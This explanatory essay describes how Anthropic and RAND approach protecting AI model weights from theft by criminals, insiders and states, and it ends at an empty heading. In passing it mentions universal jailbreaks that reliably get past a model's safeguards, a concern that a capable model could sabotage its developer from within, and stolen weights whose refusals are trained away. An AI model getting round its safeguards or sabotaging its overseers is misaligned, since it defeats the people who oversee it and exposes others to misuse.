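# Jason Clinton on state attackers and the limits of AI lab security

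## Jason Clinton, model weights and the RAND security levels

Jason Clinton is deputy chief information security officer (CISO) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and was its first CISO. Before that he spent more than a decade at Google, where he worked on ChromeOS and Android Pay and last led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser. His work there centered on advanced persistent threats, which are attackers, often working for a government, who pick a target, get in quietly and stay, sometimes for years. He joined Anthropic in April 2023, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, a biography for the software company's 2026 conference. He became deputy around autumn 2025, and still introduced himself as CISO in *Securing the AI-Powered Future* (2025), a talk in Las Vegas. His successor, Vitaly Gudanets, came from Netflix after nearly four years as CISO there,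 as Hill reported in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix*. Billington CyberSecurity Summit dates Gudanets's arrival at Netflix to November 2021.

At Anthropic, Clinton took on the problem of how a private company can protect a few very valuable files from thieves who may work for a state. A common measure of such protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024), an American research organization, wrote for AI companies' security teams and policymakers. RAND thanks Clinton by name among the experts it consulted but notes that not all of them support all of its conclusions, so the acknowledgment doesn't show what he thinks of any particular one.

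### What a thief gets

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A large language model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, called the architecture, and an enormous set of weights that those operations use. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is good. The final weights are stored in files, and RAND put the size of those files in terabytes for the largest models of 2024.

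Model weights are expensive to make. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. These figures are dated, but the gap between training and running costs is what makes theft attractive, because a thief avoids the data collection, the research and the months of computing, and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but RAND thinks he might infer it from the structure of the weights, and it is harder to keep secret anyway.

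Someone who steals the weights also escapes the lab's supervision. Ordinary users of a hosted model never have access to the weights. They send requests to servers the lab controls, where the model runs, so the lab can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These safeguards are software separate from the weights, so they don't apply when a thief runs a copy on other hardware. Training does build some restraint into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can erode it with further training.

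The lab also cannot recall a copy of the weights once it has leaked. By 2024, RAND already knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, possibly two.

RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to guard than the rest of a lab's secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and very few people need to read the whole weight file to do their jobs.

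### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and most of the others came from national security agencies, the security industry or independent AI research. With their help, RAND first sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), each with a rough ceiling on staff, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the same five definitions.

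| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
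| OC4 | 100, from hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 |

The classes sort operations, so one organization can appear in several of them. A capable hacker group's attacks count as only OC2 when it sprays them at many targets to catch the careless ones. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most. Whether a lab could keep out a state attacker (a government hacking or intelligence service, or a group working for one) therefore depends on how badly the state wants in. On this scale,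 an OC5 operation has 100 times the budget of an OC4 one.

RAND then listed 38 ways to reach the weights, in nine groups. Four groups are conventional hacking: running hostile code on the lab's machines, using stolen credentials, breaking the access controls, and bypassing them, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights in a less secure place. A fifth group is specific to AI and includes distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities without its weights. The remaining four are eavesdropping and similar access to data or networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planting a spy among the job candidates.

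RAND listed a route if it found evidence that somebody had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented judged it new but likely, or if several experts said that unpublished cases exist. The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score represents the chance that a single operation could make the route work against an average technology company with only basic protections.

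RAND assigned each defense to the lowest level whose matching attacker can feasibly use the route it blocks. Any score above 1 counted as feasible. RAND then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, because defenses interact and some have to back up others. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for all three lower classes of attacker and higher for states. A company that plans only for criminals has no reason to defend against those eight, and RAND suspects that many companies have not thought about them.

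### One lab, three attackers

Take an invented lab with one finished model, which it keeps in a cloud data center and sells to the public over the internet.

SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional criminal with a few weeks and $10,000. He looks for whatever the lab forgot, such as software without its latest update, a reused password or an employee who will click on a link. SL1, which is meant to stop amateurs, already includes multifactor login, access logs and the cloud provider's own physical security. SL2 applies the basics more thoroughly. The lab keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. It tracks every copy, manages its encryption keys centrally, requires hardware security keys for sensitive access and hires outsiders to test its defenses. These are ordinary measures, and the main danger at SL2 is that the lab has overlooked something. But SL2 does not cover insiders, whom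 RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

SL3 covers attackers such as a crime syndicate with ten professionals, several months and $1 million. At this level, the lab has to assume that the attacker already has some access or ability it did not expect. He may have bought a zero-day, a software flaw that the vendor does not yet know about, or he may be an employee. RAND puts outside criminals and disgruntled employees in the same class because stopping either takes a comparable investment, even though the defenses only partly overlap.

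The lab therefore reduces the number of people with access to the weights, and requires the rest to use a restricted software interface that makes copying harder. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The lab runs an insider-threat program, sets decoys, hires an elite outside team to attack it and checks its suppliers, including those that provide its air conditioners. It builds two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some wanted the number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

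Even in a standard operation, a top state service brings 100 people for a year, a stock of zero-days, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. At SL4, the lab builds its protections at critical points into dedicated hardware instead of trusting software and general-purpose hardware. One of these protections is an egress limit, a cap on how fast data can leave. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to copy at ten gigabits a second but about six months at one megabit a second, which gives the defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure too. Some called it incredibly useful, while others said it fails to stop thieves and gets in the way of legitimate work. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, which runs the model in a hardware-protected area designed to keep the machine's operator from reading what is inside. The lab occasionally tests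 its employees' integrity, vets its investors, and has four independent layers of security instead of two.

If the same service makes the lab one of its few top priorities, it can put 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion into the attack. SL5 requires eight layers of security, supervision of everyone who comes near the weights, suppliers that are either in-house or extremely reliable, and personal protection for executives. The weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except for the copy in production. That exception is a problem for a lab that sells its model over the internet, and RAND wanted more research on how to serve customers from a system this secure. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 not yet possible, though its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed purpose-built facilities for it.

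RAND also makes a weaker claim for the highest level, SL5. It says systems at the first four levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its attackers.

### What a level leaves out

The scale covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but not misuse by customers with legitimate access or tampering by intruders. It also doesn't rate how well a lab protects its know-how, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define separate levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. They rename the original five "weight security levels" to keep the two scales apart. They point out that a lab might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. A thief who gets the insights still has to train a model, but needs less computing power. Insights also leak through conversations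 and glimpsed screens, which a cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent.

RAND does not say which security level a given model needs. A lab has to judge that separately, based on what the model can do in the wrong hands. Most of the analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warns that the task is significantly harder for a lab whose own government is willing to break into companies in its own country.

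The word "likely" also needs qualifying, because the feasibility scores concern one operation at a time and determined attackers try again. If a route works in one of every ten operations, ten independent attempts have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The scores also describe 2024, and RAND expected some of them to change substantially. The class definitions count human professionals and their working months, so they will fit less well as AI takes over part of the hacking.

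The scale is also least certain at the levels that deal with state attackers. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the claim that SL3 measures would be enough against everybody to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Better evidence is hard to get because, according to many of the national security experts, the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

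A level is therefore a judgment about likely resistance and cannot serve as a certificate. RAND says its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A later RAND study, which drew on rules for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, found that a working regime needs capable institutions, security requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. The five levels provide only a draft of the requirements. A company that says it has reached SL3 is reporting its own reading of a benchmark, which no inspector has to confirm. RAND's scale also does not validate the similarly named ASL-3 Security Standard, the level of weight protection that Anthropic put in force in May 2025 and described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). That standard is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on which safeguards its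 models need as they grow more capable.

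## What Clinton says about state attackers

Clinton's fullest public account of protecting model weights is a December 2023 interview with VentureBeat, a technology news site. Anthropic then had roughly 300 employees, and Clinton ran a small team that handled everything from data security to physical security. He told the site that he spent "almost half of my time" thinking about how to protect "that one file", which holds Claude's weights. The file also received more of the company's security resources than anything else.

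Clinton said Anthropic cared much more about non-proliferation, which means keeping a powerful technology away from people who would misuse it, than about guarding valuable property, though he knew some people saw it as an ordinary company doing the latter. The thieves he worried about ranged from opportunistic criminals and terrorist groups to well-resourced state operations. A company's motive affects how much security is enough. If it is protecting property, it can compare the cost of a defense with the money it would lose to a thief. But if stolen weights could help somebody do serious violence, most of the damage would fall on outsiders, so the company's own losses would be a poor guide to what it should spend. A company that sells access to its model has good reason to guard the weights under either motive, so its conduct alone can't show which one it has.

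Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's report on weights, was blunter in the same article, saying the industry was "not on track" to protect weights from the attackers who would want them in a few years. Clinton described more practical difficulties. Security engineers were scarce, new chips and computing clusters kept arriving, and he had to keep the weights safe without slowing the researchers.

### The open-source objection

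Other people in the article thought the effort was futile or misguided. William Falcon, chief executive of the AI software company Lightning AI, said it was "too late" to worry about leaks, because people already knew how to train models and could download weights for free. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that security usually comes from openness, because anyone can inspect an open system, while a secret one depends on nobody finding out how it works. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton asked in a policy brief how much risk open models add to what closed models and older technology already allow, and found little evidence either way.

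Falcon's point applies to published models, but not to a better, unreleased model that a thief might want. Patry's argument works well for ordinary software, whose users can find and repair flaws, but the victims of a misused model are often not its users. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made this point in the article, citing people whom identity thieves target with deepfakes.

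The question about added risk is harder to answer. Clinton conceded that the open models available at the time "do not pose the biggest risks that we're concerned about", and concluded that governments should regulate the most advanced models first. His case for guarding the weights was therefore mostly about future models, and depended on the labs staying ahead of any model the public could download.

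In the interview, Clinton also predicted that within "a year, maybe two years" everybody would go from planning for Patch Tuesday, the day each month when Microsoft releases its security fixes, to installing fixes every day. He expected this because attackers would soon find flaws much more easily. The change should have been complete by the end of 2025, but in June 2026 Clinton was still urging organizations to fix flaws faster. His reason has held up better than his timetable, since Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, had discovered unknown flaws in every major web browser and operating system.

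### Talks in 2024 and 2025

Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) lists Clinton among the presenters at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2024. The institute's event page has no recording of his talk, so this account relies on an automated summary, which is more reliable for the topics than for the details. According to the summary, Clinton described Anthropic as a target for states and wanted it to borrow defenses that had worked at larger technology companies. Anthropic relied on cloud companies to run its models because their security was better than anything a small firm could build. This puts the model weights on machines that another company's staff operate. Clinton's defense against insiders, including those who work for a state, was confidential computing, with Amazon's Nitro system as an example.

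Foresight Institute's report on the workshop summarizes a talk on egress limits by Keri Warr, a security engineer at Anthropic. Warr reasoned that a small part of a model is useless to a thief, so capping egress could prevent theft without hindering researchers. RAND's experts were divided on both parts of that claim.

In the same month, Clinton joined security chiefs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on *Securing the Black Box*, a podcast by de la Garza, Knight and colleagues (2024). Its topics included state hackers' misuse of models, which is a different problem from weight theft and comes up more often in his later appearances.

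Clinton also mentioned state-linked hackers in a 2025 talk in Las Vegas about how AI would change corporate IT. He said his job was to protect Anthropic but did not discuss states stealing its weights. His examples were hackers who used AI models. North Koreans had used models in schemes to get hired as remote IT workers, and a "state-associated actor" had used one to automate a ransomware attack. Clinton said Anthropic only sees the attackers who use its own service. He also imagined an amateur with $100 of model use carrying out an attack as complex as the one on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. On RAND's scale, such a person would have a hobbyist's budget but a professional gang's abilities.

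Clinton guessed that human code review, a standard defense against a single rogue employee, is "maybe 25% effective" at ordinary companies, because reviewers approve changes that look too complicated to check. He offered no data for this estimate. His remark also applies to a lab with model weights to protect, because RAND's SL3 relies on a second person's approval for sensitive actions, which does little if that person approves without checking.

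He also compared AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, to employees who gain more access over time. Since companies were adopting agents too fast to prevent every failure, he wanted security teams to focus on detecting and responding to problems. Detecting the theft of model weights only helps if the alarm goes off before the copy is complete, and the main use of an egress limit is to slow the copying enough for that to happen.

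### The defender's advantage

On June 24, 2026, Clinton gave a keynote at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco that linked the weights to a larger argument about software security. In the abstract, Clinton (2026) predicted that in two to five years software would stop shipping with security bugs, because every developer would run a model as strong as Mythos on new code before releasing it. In the slides, *The Permanent Defender Advantage has a Single Point of Failure* (2026), he argues that this is possible because software can go wrong in only a limited number of ways that are useful to an attacker. A developer who searches first, with a model as good as the attacker's, could find all of them. Clinton calls the result a permanent defender advantage, though he expects industrial control systems and critical infrastructure to take longer to reach it.

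The defenders' advantage depends on keeping the weights secure, according to the abstract: "If those weights leak, the advantage inverts overnight." That is hard to reconcile with the word "permanent". If developers had removed every useful bug, a thief with the same model would find nothing either. A leak would do most of its damage earlier, while old software is still full of flaws and defenders are ahead only because they have a model the attackers lack. It would also hurt operators who are slow to update, and the theft of a newer model than the one that checked the software could put everyone at risk again. Clinton's warning is therefore more convincing for the next few years than for the later period he predicts.

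Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to the kind of model that Clinton thinks every developer will need. According to the abstract, customers who can't rely on that access will turn to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Clinton therefore wants the models used as widely as possible without being leaked. Those aims conflict because every additional data center that runs a model is another place to steal it from. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), a trade-press report on the keynote, says he argued that labs need hardware-based protection to run their models safely in many data centers.

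### How confidential computing works

Encryption can protect a file in storage and in transit, but a computer needs the unencrypted weights to run a model, and whoever controls the computer can normally read them then. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist but are not yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). The paper describes a design that decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, so RAND's recommendation of confidential computing and the paper's case for it are not independent.

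The design works in five steps:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a key management system, which decides who may use it.
2. The compute provider, the company whose data center runs the model, starts a small loading program inside a hardware-protected area called an enclave. The hardware keeps all other software out of the enclave's memory, including the operating system, and switches off debugging tools. The encrypted weights come in through a single narrow channel.
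3. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the loading program and the software under it, and signs the result. This is called attestation. The signed document also contains a temporary public key, whose private half stays in the enclave.
4. The key management system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, it locks the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it over. Only the enclave can unlock it.
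5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answers.

Suppose a rogue administrator at the compute provider wants the weights. He can copy the encrypted files, but he has no key. If he rewrites the loading program to save the decrypted weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the key management system won't release the key. He can't read the enclave's memory either, unless he finds a way around the hardware's protections.

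Large models also need specialized AI chips, which are separate from a computer's main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Some chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, can decrypt the weights in their own private memory. Engineers can attach other chips to an enclave on the main processor, but the paper calls this approach "not airtight" because data travels unencrypted between the two. Clinton's slides mention advances in this kind of protection in Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's hardware.

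Nitro is Amazon's version of the system. Engineers package the loading program as an enclave image, and a driver inside the running enclave gets the attestation document from the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. A key management system can then be set to release the key only to that enclave. Amazon designed Nitro so that its own operators have no access to customers' data, and promises this in its service terms. Outsiders can hardly check this themselves, but the security consultancy NCC Group examined Amazon's claims in 2023, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite its review as verification.

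### Where the protection stops

The design protects a model only while it is running. During training, the weights exist in readable form unless the lab trains inside an enclave too, and one careless backup can expose them. The paper sets out a reference design and does not report how much of Claude's computing uses it.

The decryption key is another weak point. If the lab uses the cloud company's own key management system, which is the most convenient choice, an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, edit the access rule and decrypt them without attacking an enclave. The cloud company could also get around its own rules. For SL4 and SL5, RAND wants the key created and kept inside the enclave, which prevents this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is difficult to build with some current enclaves because they have no permanent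 storage.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is secure. A bug in the approved loading program could leak the weights, and so could malicious code that an intruder inserts while engineers are building it. If the lab retires a faulty version but forgets to cancel that version's access to the key, an attacker can start it and exploit the fault.

State attackers have the greatest advantage in attacking hardware. The paper lists flaws in processors and AI chips, physical attacks on the machines, and tampering with parts before they reach the data center. An attacker can also steal the encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, sets the goal of making access to an enclave "not an economically or logically viable attack". Whether an attack is economical depends on the attacker's budget and priorities.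 A criminal gang may well give up and look for an easier victim, while a state that has made the lab a top priority can afford to continue.

### The open-weight forecast

Clinton gave a shorter timeline in his keynote, warning that advanced hacking abilities could reach open-weight models in the next 7 to 10 months, according to Converge Digest. He cited recent intrusions against institutions in Southeast Asia in which hackers linked to China had allegedly used AI models. He also said that Mythos's hacking skill was an unintended result of training it to write better code, so he expected every major model to reach a similar level eventually. In the meantime, he advised designing networks on the assumption that an intruder is already inside, using AI to detect attacks, and fixing flaws faster.

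Counted from the keynote, the forecast date falls between late January and late April 2027. The article also gives 7 to 10 months as the current lag between open-weight and leading closed models, which implies earlier dates. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so with that lag open models would match it between November 2026 and February 2027.

Other people have given both earlier and later estimates. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos, the security executive Alex Stamos gave defenders "something like six months". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a Semafor event in April that Chinese open models would have such abilities within a year and a half. Counted from April, Stamos's six months ended in October 2026, and Clark's year and a half ends in October 2027.

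The forecast also implies a limit to what secrecy can achieve. If open models catch up within a year, guarding the weights of Mythos gives defenders a lead of some months, and the lab needs a newer model to extend it. Clinton could set open models aside in 2023 because they were weak, but by 2026 he was using their progress as a deadline.

### What Clinton has not said

Most of Clinton's other appearances deal with related subjects. He discussed data privacy on the podcast AI Confidential, in the episode *Protecting Our Future from AI With Jason Clinton (Anthropic)* (2024), and the growth of computing power in a Cloud Security Alliance talk, *An Update from the LLM Scaling Laws Frontier* (2025). According to its program, a keynote at SANS's *SEC536*, a security training course, covers Anthropic's view of state hackers who use AI. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*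 describes Clinton's short reply to a critic in 2025 about the insiders whom Anthropic's policy excludes.

Clinton is not known to have claimed that Anthropic can stop a determined state, or to have admitted that it can't. A security chief has reasons to avoid saying either, since attackers could take the claim as a challenge and learn from the admission where to try.

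## Anthropic's 2025 protections and the dispute over insiders

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its ASL-3 protections. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard makes it harder for customers to misuse a model, mainly through classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The ASL-3 Security Standard protects the model's weights. Both standards apply to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

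Anthropic called the step precautionary because it had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had stayed well below the threshold. But Opus 4 did clearly better on test tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still evaluating the model and might drop the protections if the results allowed. It wanted to get them working before a model definitely needed them.

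The policy left Anthropic less choice than the word "precautionary" suggests. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) requires the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model is below it. Anthropic couldn't show this for Opus 4, so it had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard whether or not the model later turned out to be dangerous. This made the exact wording of the standard matter a great deal in the days before the release.

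### The main controls

Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls, many of which follow the practice of other security-conscious organizations. Under one of them, two-person approval, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person has to approve the request when it is made, and the permission is temporary. This should make it harder for an intruder who takes over a single account to reach the weights.

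Employees' computers run only programs from an approved list, which blocks less sophisticated malware. Changes to sensitive code need a cryptographic signature and sometimes extra reviews, and Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes. Anthropic also sets decoys for intruders. In its October 2024 plans for ASL-3, it mentioned fake model weights as an example.

The egress limit is the least conventional control. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the limit allows one megabyte per second out of the secure network. Copying the weights out would take about 11.6 days, or about 116 days at a tenth of that speed. These times hold only if the limit applies to all outgoing traffic combined. If the network has ten exits, each with its own limit of 0.1 megabytes per second, an intruder who can use all of them can still copy the weights in about 11.6 days.

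Anthropic did not say what its limits were. It called them preliminary and expected to reach rates "over time" that would make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, so the limits were not yet that low in May 2025. Setting them had already forced the company to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect intruders. It thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

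Anthropic had estimated that the standard would require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and it reported that 5.2 percent did. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls as further work, so some existed at launch. Companies that host Claude must implement equivalent controls, including protections against insider threats.

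### Who the standard covers

The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. The policy and the report on the new protections specify which attackers this includes.

| Type of attacker | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| States | Programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or a compromised insider |
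| Outside groups | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from zero-days |
| Insiders | Basic insiders | Sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders |

The largest gap is that Anthropic's 2025 protections exclude every state that picks Anthropic as its target. As on RAND's scale, the same government hackers can be included or excluded, depending on whether they attack thousands of companies at once or spend a year studying Anthropic.

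Anthropic justified the exclusion by saying further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. This argument makes sense for weapons, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can bring a beginner up to a basic level. It doesn't address states that want the weights for something else, such as hacking or catching up in AI.

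### The change of May 14

Eight days before the release, Anthropic reduced what it promised about insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had committed the company to mitigating "most insider risk", except that from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 committed it to mitigating the risk from basic insiders, and excluded any who were sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote.

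A "sophisticated" insider here is one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Skill is irrelevant, so a skilled hacker in the sales department would normally count as a basic insider, while an engineer with routine access counts as sophisticated even if they know nothing about crime. The excluded group therefore includes employees who can request access through the two-person system. Anthropic applies that control to them but does not promise that it would stop them.

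Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first concerned weapons. Anthropic worried about large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a way of writing requests that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It believed the few employees capable of theft made little difference to that risk. The second concerned models that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher, which the standard also covers. Anthropic thought the main danger there was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

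The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security standard at the last minute in order to meet it (Greenblatt, 2025, *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*). He pointed out that outsiders could not tell how many employees the change excluded, because Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights. If the phrase covers every way of working with the weights except a tightly restricted interface, he thought the change could exclude a high share of the staff.

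Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could leave out these insiders and still be highly protected against organized criminals, who typically break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. The standard technically still covers such an attack, since the attacker is a criminal and the employee is a victim. Some defenses also work only against outsiders. A physical key, for example, can stop a stranger with a stolen password but not the employee who owns the key. But Greenblatt's objection is hard to answer once a criminal controls the employee's laptop, because the criminal's actions then look much like the employee's own, and Anthropic needs defenses that would work against both.

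He had some sympathy for Anthropic's reasoning about weapons, although he noted that a model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread widely. He disagreed more firmly about AI research, because ASL-3 security has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold. By then, a stolen copy could greatly speed up a less careful developer's work.

The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic could not have met the older version of the standard. He had no direct evidence of this, and he listed innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. He didn't think that a period of weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal in itself, and he considered other companies' commitments worse. He was more bothered by how much outsiders had to take on trust.

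### Insiders in the later versions

Anthropic dropped the definitions of insiders when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections but no longer lists who is in or out of scope. Anthropic explained that fixed lists of controls had proved too rigid for planning how to protect future models.

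Anthropic's policy now discusses insiders in connection with AI that could dramatically speed up research. For that stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. It also recommends that every leading lab make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, up to the chief executive, would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting this recommendation on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July 8, 2026, takes the same approach. The company has become more ambitious about insiders at future labs, but its policy no longer defines which insiders the present protections should stop.

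### The dispute over compute providers

In November 2025, when version 2.2 was still in force, Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude, as Amazon and Google already did. On the same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, posted an argument there that he had sent Anthropic in a similar version one or two months earlier. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argued that the company was probably in breach of its policy.

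Habryka started from the list of attackers, which includes corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These compute providers develop their own AI models and run Claude's weights in many of their ordinary data centers. If a senior executive ordered a theft, Habryka argued, the provider's team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine of its choice. Protecting a computer from people in that position is extremely hard. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had described the measures needed, and Habryka noted that most were not yet standard practice.

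Habryka considered two exclusions that might clear Anthropic. The first was for the ten or so groups with state-level resources. He thought it did not apply, because a provider would need neither a state's backing nor zero-days to steal from its own data center, and because a list of groups as capable as Amazon and Google would be much longer than ten. The second was for insiders, but everyone he had asked took that word to mean people who work at Anthropic. He also guessed, with little confidence, that Microsoft's security was weak enough to let in other attackers.

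Clinton opened an account on the forum to reply. He wrote that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to all of its deployment environments and had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He agreed that any such exception would have been a violation, but he could not discuss specific partnerships. His reply did not establish that these protections could stop a particular attacker, so Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that no provider could extract the weights, even with an executive's support.

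Clinton's answer is public only through Habryka, who reported that Clinton replied very briefly, saying that the May 14 change addressed the concern, and added some remarks off the record. Clinton's two replies are compatible, because Anthropic could apply the same standard and the same exclusions everywhere. But the May 14 change helps Anthropic here only if a provider's staff count as insiders.

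Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also wrote at first that the May 14 change put the threat out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a plan. Habryka objected that this reading would absurdly let Anthropic send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive, accept his promise not to use them, and still be in compliance.

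Karnofsky replied that a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, seemed closer to his own reading. He thought it natural to group everyone with authorized access together, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and a company has its own motives for keeping the group small. His main concern at this level of AI was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he did not think theft by a provider added much to that risk.

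Habryka estimated that the broad definition made 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, while he and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100 from reading the policy. Karnofsky didn't believe that thousands of people at the providers had authorized access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights" and does not contain the word "authorized". Karnofsky explained that he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

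Under Karnofsky's explanation, the standard does cover many of the providers' staff. Anthropic has promised to be highly protected against, for example, a technician who can touch the machines but has no authorization to access the weights. Karnofsky accepted this and had the impression that Anthropic did have such protection, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this unlikely but did not know how to pursue the question further. Neither established which people at the providers have authorization, so it remained unclear whether the standard covers the executives in Habryka's scenario. Karnofsky said he would argue for clearer wording in the next version, but that version dropped the disputed definitions.

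### Would a provider try?

Habryka considered an attempt unlikely. He estimated a chance of about 50 percent that at least one of the three companies has a capable team, and about 6 percent that any of them would, within a year, think it worth the risk to try to take a competitor's weights this way. Like his count of insiders, these are personal estimates. The 6 percent covers only a company's willingness to try, and an attempt could fail.

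Habryka explained the possible motive in an exchange with Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur. He supposed that 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights would raise its chance of having one by ten percentage points, and that it had a 10 percent chance of getting caught. The expected gain would then be 3 percent of the company's value, so the theft would pay if getting caught cost less than 30 percent of that value. Hodak answered that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives would go to prison, and that nobody would treat it as a business calculation. Habryka cited Volkswagen as a counterexample, because it cheated on emissions tests although it had, in his view, much less to gain.

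A low chance of an attempt reduces the danger, but it doesn't put Anthropic in compliance, because the company promised protection against classes of attackers and did not limit that promise to those with a strong motive.

### The promise and the protection

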